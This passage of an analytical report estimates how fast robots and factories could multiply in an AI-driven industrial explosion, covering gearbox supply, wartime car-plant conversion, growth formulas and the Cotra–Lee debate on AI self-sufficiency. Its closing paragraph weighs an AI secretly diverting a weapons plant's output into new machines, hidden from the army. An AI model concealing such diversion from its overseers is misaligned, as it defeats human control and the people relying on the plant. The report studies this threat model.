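Just to stay switched on, the AI would have to maintain its power supply and the buildings that house its chips. It could make some extra copies of itself by running more efficient software on the same chips, but further growth would take more hardware. Robots would have to mine pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power stations. The AI would also need factories to make the robots, and machine tools to cut metal parts for robots, factories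 and more machine tools.

An AI could have all the necessary skills and still fail Cotra's test. If people were still maintaining the power stations when they died, the AI might not be able to build enough robots to replace them before the power failed.

| What the industry needs | What a drone or shell plant has |
|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | Nothing |
| Power stations | At most its own supply |
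| Chip plants | Nothing, since drone makers buy their chips |
| Machine tools | A shell plant uses many, but other companies make them |
| Robots | Floor space, assemblers and some of the parts |
| Repair | Mechanics, who are people |

### Parts and skills that carry over

An FPV drone and a humanoid robot have many kinds of parts in common, but the robot's joints need several that a drone lacks.

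| Part | FPV drone | Humanoid robot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, camera, motion sensors, wiring | Yes | Yes, often larger | Small |
| Circuit boards | Flight controller and radio | Joint controllers and a link to a computer | Moderate |
| Frame | Light carbon fiber | Must carry loads and survive falls | Moderate |
| Motors | Four, which turn propellers directly | At every joint, usually with gears | Moderate |
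| Precision gears and joint sensors | None | At every major joint | Large |
| Hands | None | Dozens of small moving parts | Large |

Gears are the hardest robot parts to get in quantity. A drone motor spins fast with little turning force, but a robot's leg needs to move slowly with a lot of force. A reducer, a set of precise gears between the motor and the joint, lowers the speed and raises the force. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers. Planetary gearboxes are the type that suits load-bearing joints such as thighs, and Epoch AI estimates that the world makes about 3 million of them a year. At six per robot, that is enough for 500,000 humanoids if all of them went to humanoids. By comparison, a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of the cameras that factories already make.

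Floor space would be much easier to find. Epoch AI estimates that a plant could build about 0.09 humanoid robots per square foot each year, close to the figure for cars. At that rate, Arsenal-1 could build 450,000 a year in its full 5 million square feet, but this would require about 90 percent of the world's current supply of planetary gearboxes.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) points out that a humanoid uses broadly the same kinds of parts as a car. But Elon Musk told analysts in July 2026 that there was "no existing supply chain" for Tesla's Optimus robot, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Tesla was then still installing its first Optimus production lines in a former car building.

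Humanoid robot parts can be expensive even if industry already makes enough similar components to build many more humanoids. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* explains that electric-car suppliers make similar components but have little reason to mass-produce robot versions, because robot makers order so few. The parts for one humanoid therefore cost roughly $30,000 to $150,000. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* presents supply as less of a problem. It counts a humanoid as about four industrial arms' worth of components, so the roughly 500,000 arms that customers installed in 2023 correspond to 125,000 humanoids. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025.

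A drone plant is less useful for making machine tools, which need heavy, rigid frames and very accurate screws and bearings. A shell plant is more useful because its workers already heat, press and cut steel, and the same processes could produce shafts, gear blanks and parts of machine frames. Reducers need tolerances of a few micrometers, but not the clean rooms that chips need.

In principle, metalworking equipment can reproduce itself. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* repeats an old observation that a machine shop can make any of its own parts, given steel, a machinist and enough time. Its author later estimated, in a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, that a shop with human staff could duplicate its equipment in about a year. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also gives a duplication time of one year for a 100-ton lunar factory, which NASA proposed in the early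 1980s but nobody has built.

But a shell plant is much less versatile than a machine shop. Scranton's presses and lathes turn one kind of billet into one kind of tube, and Mesquite's machines could not handle even a slightly different shell. An AI that needed machine tools would get more use from the plant's steel supply and mechanics than from most of its production line.

### What car plants contributed in wartime

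People usually cite the conversion of American car plants in the Second World War as evidence that factories can change products quickly. Epoch AI calculates that annual growth in American output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold for fighters and from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold for tanks. A reader commenting on *How quickly could robots scale up* guessed, after a quick look at the data, that combat aircraft production rose tenfold in one or two years and then roughly doubled each year.

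The car companies could transfer mainly general resources: managers who understood mass production, trained metalworkers, suppliers and adaptable machine tools. The dies that stamped car doors were useless for a bomber's wing. Ford put up a new building at Willow Run, Michigan, for its B-24 bombers. Synthetic rubber had almost no existing industry to convert, and although output grew 4.65-fold a year, the industry still took four years to build up.

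Robot bodies are probably more like the tanks, because car plants already have presses, welding lines and people who can assemble motors and wiring. Epoch AI thinks an American car plant could switch its assembly lines in 6 to 10 months. Reducers are probably more like the rubber, because no comparably large group of factories is available to convert to precision gears.

Gearbox supply is a problem for the most ambitious conversion estimate. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd starts from world production of 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each. If half that weight could go into 80-kilogram robots instead, the plants could build about 840 million a year, which he rounds to a billion. He thinks the conversion might take under five years. But 840 million humanoids a year would need about 5 billion planetary gearboxes, some 1,700 times what the world makes now. Todd acknowledges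 that a shortage of some input, such as a particular sensor, might hold production back.

Epoch AI's estimate for robots accounts for these shortages. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Epoch thinks that factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. The estimate assumes human managers and workers throughout, so an AI that ran the factories well might produce more.

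### How fast could machines build more machines?

Once robots can do all the physical work, they can build factories that build more robots. Forethought calls the resulting acceleration an industrial explosion. It expects microscopic machines to follow eventually.

The basic arithmetic fits in one formula:

g = s/k − d

Here g is the yearly growth rate, s is the share of output that goes back into machines and buildings, k is the value of the machines and buildings needed for each dollar of yearly output, and d is the fraction of them that wears out each year. If k is 2, a dollar of machines and buildings produces 50 cents of output a year. If all of that output goes back into machines and buildings, their total value grows by 50 percent a year, minus the fraction that wears out.

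*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* says equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year and buildings 2 to 4 percent. The table uses an assumed rate of 8 percent for a mix of the two. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, g.

| Share reinvested (s) | Capital per unit of yearly output (k) | Growth (g) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 2% | 35 years |
| 50% | 2 | 17% | 4 years |
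| 100% | 2 | 42% | 20 months |
| 50% | 1 | 42% | 20 months |
| 100% | 1 | 92% | 9 months |

The top row roughly describes a rich country today. Binder says people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Investing more would not help much, because the new factories would have no workers. Robots would remove that limit and could also run the machines at night. Running each machine twice as many hours cuts k from 2 to 1.

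#### Forethought's estimate

Forethought bases k on American manufacturing in 2022, which added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, manufacturing would take 5.4/2.6, or about 2.1, years to produce as much capital as it uses. Forethought's research note gives both figures in billions, but they must be in trillions, because $5.4 billion would pay for only about ten plants like Mesquite. The ratio is the same either way.

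This calculation leaves out wear, which makes its estimate too short, and the output of equipment added along the way, which makes it too long. With both included, the formula gives about 21 months. Forethought also considers the time and human labor needed to build factories, but thinks round-the-clock operation more than makes up for the labor.

Forethought's largest adjustment is for better management. It guesses that very capable AI could make the same machines and robots two to four times as productive, and concludes that the first doubling would take about a year or less. Without this adjustment, the estimate stays near two years. The adjustment is much less certain than the original ratio because nobody has seen a factory managed by such AI.

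Forethought then estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought raises this estimate to one or two years because new factories cost more than renting space in old ones, and building them within weeks would be extremely expensive. It then lowers the estimate to about a year because AI would replace the office staff. Forethought gives this method less weight.

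#### Binder's estimate

A single ratio for manufacturing leaves out the mines, power stations and builders that supply it. Binder includes them by using the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Wassily Leontief, who developed this kind of table in the 1930s, used his in 1945 to project how much steel the US would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

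The calculation works as follows. For each industry, Binder takes the materials it uses per dollar of output, the equipment and buildings it needs, and how fast they wear out. He replaces wages with the cost of robots and computing. He then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that can grow fastest if everything left over becomes new capital. Every industry in this mix grows at the same rate:

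x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's output. Ax is the output that other industries use up as materials, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is new capital. The matrix B records how much of each kind of equipment each industry needs. With only one industry, the equation reduces to the simple formula above, where s is the share of output left after subtracting materials.

Binder finds that such an economy could double in about a year, or in 20 months if it reinvested half its output. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a longer technical version, allows for construction delays and poorer ores and estimates doubling times between 9 months and 1.2 years with full reinvestment. It also estimates that if robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories kept their present hours, the economy would still double in just over two years, because robots make up only a small part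 of the equipment.

Forethought and Binder both estimate about a year, but they are not fully independent sources. Both use data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and Forethought thanks Binder for suggesting its capital-ratio method. Their agreement therefore mainly shows that a simple calculation and a detailed one give similar results from similar data.

#### What would slow it down?

A plant under construction produces nothing, and the delay matters more as growth gets faster. Suppose equipment produces half its own value in new equipment each year, and ignore wear. Without delays, the stock of equipment doubles in 17 months. If new equipment takes a year to start working, doubling takes 24 months. With a two-year delay, about as long as Mesquite was open without producing a usable part, doubling takes 29 months.

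A shortage of power could limit growth more than a shortage of machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* calculates how long each industry's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. With current technology, this takes about 19 days for machine shops, 29 days for machine-tool makers and almost 19 months for solar power stations. An economy that ran on solar power could double only about every 17 months, compared with every 7 months for one that kept using fossil fuels. The forging and machining equipment in a shell plant would therefore add capacity that an automated economy could already expand fairly quickly.

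Chips are harder to assess. One reader of *Part 1* argued that production of the most advanced chips might be too complex to double every year. The author replied that chip plants are a small share of total capital, but admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and that a large category in the data might hide a bottleneck.

The economy also has to change before it can double every year, because today's factories make too little machinery. Binder's model holds people's living standards steady and lets everything else shift toward growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* finds that energy production, its best single measure of the economy's size, would take 2.4 years to double if factories ran around the clock and 4.3 years if they kept their present hours. Once the economy had made this shift, the next doubling would take about half as long or a little more.

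### From 10,000 robots to 10 million

Growing from 10,000 robots to 10 million is a 1,000-fold increase, or about ten doublings. At one doubling a year, this would take ten years. Epoch AI recently estimated that humanoid robot production doubles every six months, which would shorten the time to five years, but it warns that the trend starts from a tiny base and that most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The world's robot population took six years to double most recently, and at that rate the increase would take 60 years.

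Growth may also speed up as robots get cheaper to make. Forethought estimates that, across the whole economy, every three doublings of production halve the cost and so double the growth rate. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three half a year each and so on, all ten would take about five and a half years. That would require gears, motors and power to get cheaper together. If one of them did not, it would limit how fast robot production could grow.

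A robot industry could start small and still grow large within about twelve years. *Part 2* considers investors who put part of the economy's output into a fully automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. If they put in 13 percent a year, the sector would match the rest of the economy after about five years. If they put in 0.1 percent, it would take about twelve. The sector grows at the same rate in both cases, so a few weapons plants would be enough to start an industrial explosion if they had everything else they needed.

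### Hands, repairs and the last human task

In their published debate, Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about when the robots will be good enough. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never happening.

Lee expects that once a robot prototype has all the necessary human abilities, it will take 10 to 20 years to build between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. Growing from 10,000 robots to that many takes 13 to 17 doublings, or about one a year. His view of how quickly production could grow is therefore close to Forethought's and Binder's, but he doesn't think a suitable robot exists yet to start from.

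He is cautious because of his experience as a reporter. Six years earlier, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot, but the robots are still uncommon, and he can't say exactly why. Cotra thinks control software limits today's humanoid robots more than their bodies do. If she is right, a software advance could make thousands of existing robots useful almost at once.

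Lee's first example of inadequate hardware is robot hands. A human hand has many touch sensors, and robots still struggle to pick things up without crushing them. Binder replies that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers with no sense of touch, and that operators have handled radioactive material with remote arms since the late 1940s. Lee partly accepts this, saying that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned machines to suit them, for instance with bigger knobs.

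The cost of repairs may be a better objection. Lee describes a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. Binder's $30,000 robot does $30 worth of work an hour around the clock, so it takes six weeks to pay for itself. If it lasted only one week, it would earn back a sixth of its cost. But if another robot could replace the elbow motor in an hour, the weekly breakdown would take up less than 1 percent of its working time, and the only other expense would be the motor. The objection therefore depends on whether robots can repair each other, which requires fairly good hands.

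Lee also doubts that companies will pay to automate everything. A machine bolted to the floor can often do most of a job more cheaply than a humanoid, as long as a person brings it the parts. He therefore expects companies to keep hiring people for the last few percent of many jobs. The interviewer, Clara Collier, raised the related problem that an AI needs thousands of obscure components, and nobody has much incentive to automate the production of any one of them. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots could learn many such jobs without a separate development project for each.

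Binder has a different reply to the problem of leftover tasks. If people still have to do one task in 20, the workers who used to do the other 19 can move to that task, so production can grow twentyfold before it needs more people. That is a little over four doublings, so if production doubles every year, engineers have more than four years to automate the task.

This works well if the task is in the same place as the workers. If robots took over 95% of the work at a Chilean copper mine with 100 workers, five people could run it at its old output, and all 100 could run it at twenty times that. But a mine can't usually grow twentyfold, so the extra copper would have to come from new mines, perhaps in deserts where nobody lives. The 95 spare workers would need to move there and learn the job. A worker who had lost an office job in Ohio would have to move further and learn more. Companies could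 pay people to move and retrain, as they already do for remote mines, but this would take up some of the four years.

Binder's reply shows that an economy can grow quickly while it still needs a few people, whereas Cotra asks whether it can keep going without them. If nobody remained to do the twentieth task, the mine would stop once its stocks ran out, however well the robots did the other 19. Another post in Planned Obsolescence makes the same point about machinery in general. Tractors have made farmers far more productive, but if nobody could farm, the tractors would stand still and there would be no harvest. Cotra uses the word "adequacy" only for the point at which machines in an industry could produce anything at all on their own.

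Both debaters named evidence that would change their minds. Lee would watch how many humanoid robots companies build, what the robots cost and how easy they are to repair. Cotra would look at the quality of robot hands. She would also like someone to map the whole chain of AI production and count how many people it still needs. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today.

### Would a weapons plant be a good place to start?

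A robot plant is the obvious choice for making robots. Its engineers already know how to make joints that last and find out why they fail, and at FANUC's plant, robots already help build robots. Car plants have less of this knowledge but far more capacity. The world makes 90 million cars a year. At about 0.1 cars a year per square foot, that would take some 900 million square feet of factories, 180 times the planned size of Arsenal-1. A robot industry that began with Arsenal-1 alone would have to double seven or eight times to reach that size.

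Electronics plants would be of limited use, because they mostly make things that are already plentiful, such as cameras and circuit boards. The same is true of drone plants, which also depend on electronics plants for many of their parts. Arsenal-1 would probably be the easiest weapons plant in this report to convert, because Anduril designed its floor and training for frequent changes of product, but it would still rely on hundreds of people.

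A weapons plant's advantage is political. *Part 2* notes that a military buildup could push investment far above normal levels. Binder adds that a country with a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year would have four times its rival's production. Governments that believed this would have a strong reason to pay for robots as well as drones.

Weapons don't build anything, so a drone counts as consumption in the growth formula, whether it sits in a depot or explodes. If an AI could secretly put only a tenth of a plant's output into new machines, the plant would grow by about 2 percent a year and take 35 years to double, even if it ran around the clock. To grow much faster without outside money, the plant would have to stop delivering most of its weapons, which the army would notice. If the government paid for the expansion, the AI would not need to hide it, but the government would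 have to agree to buy factories and robots instead of more weapons, as happens in *AI 2027*.
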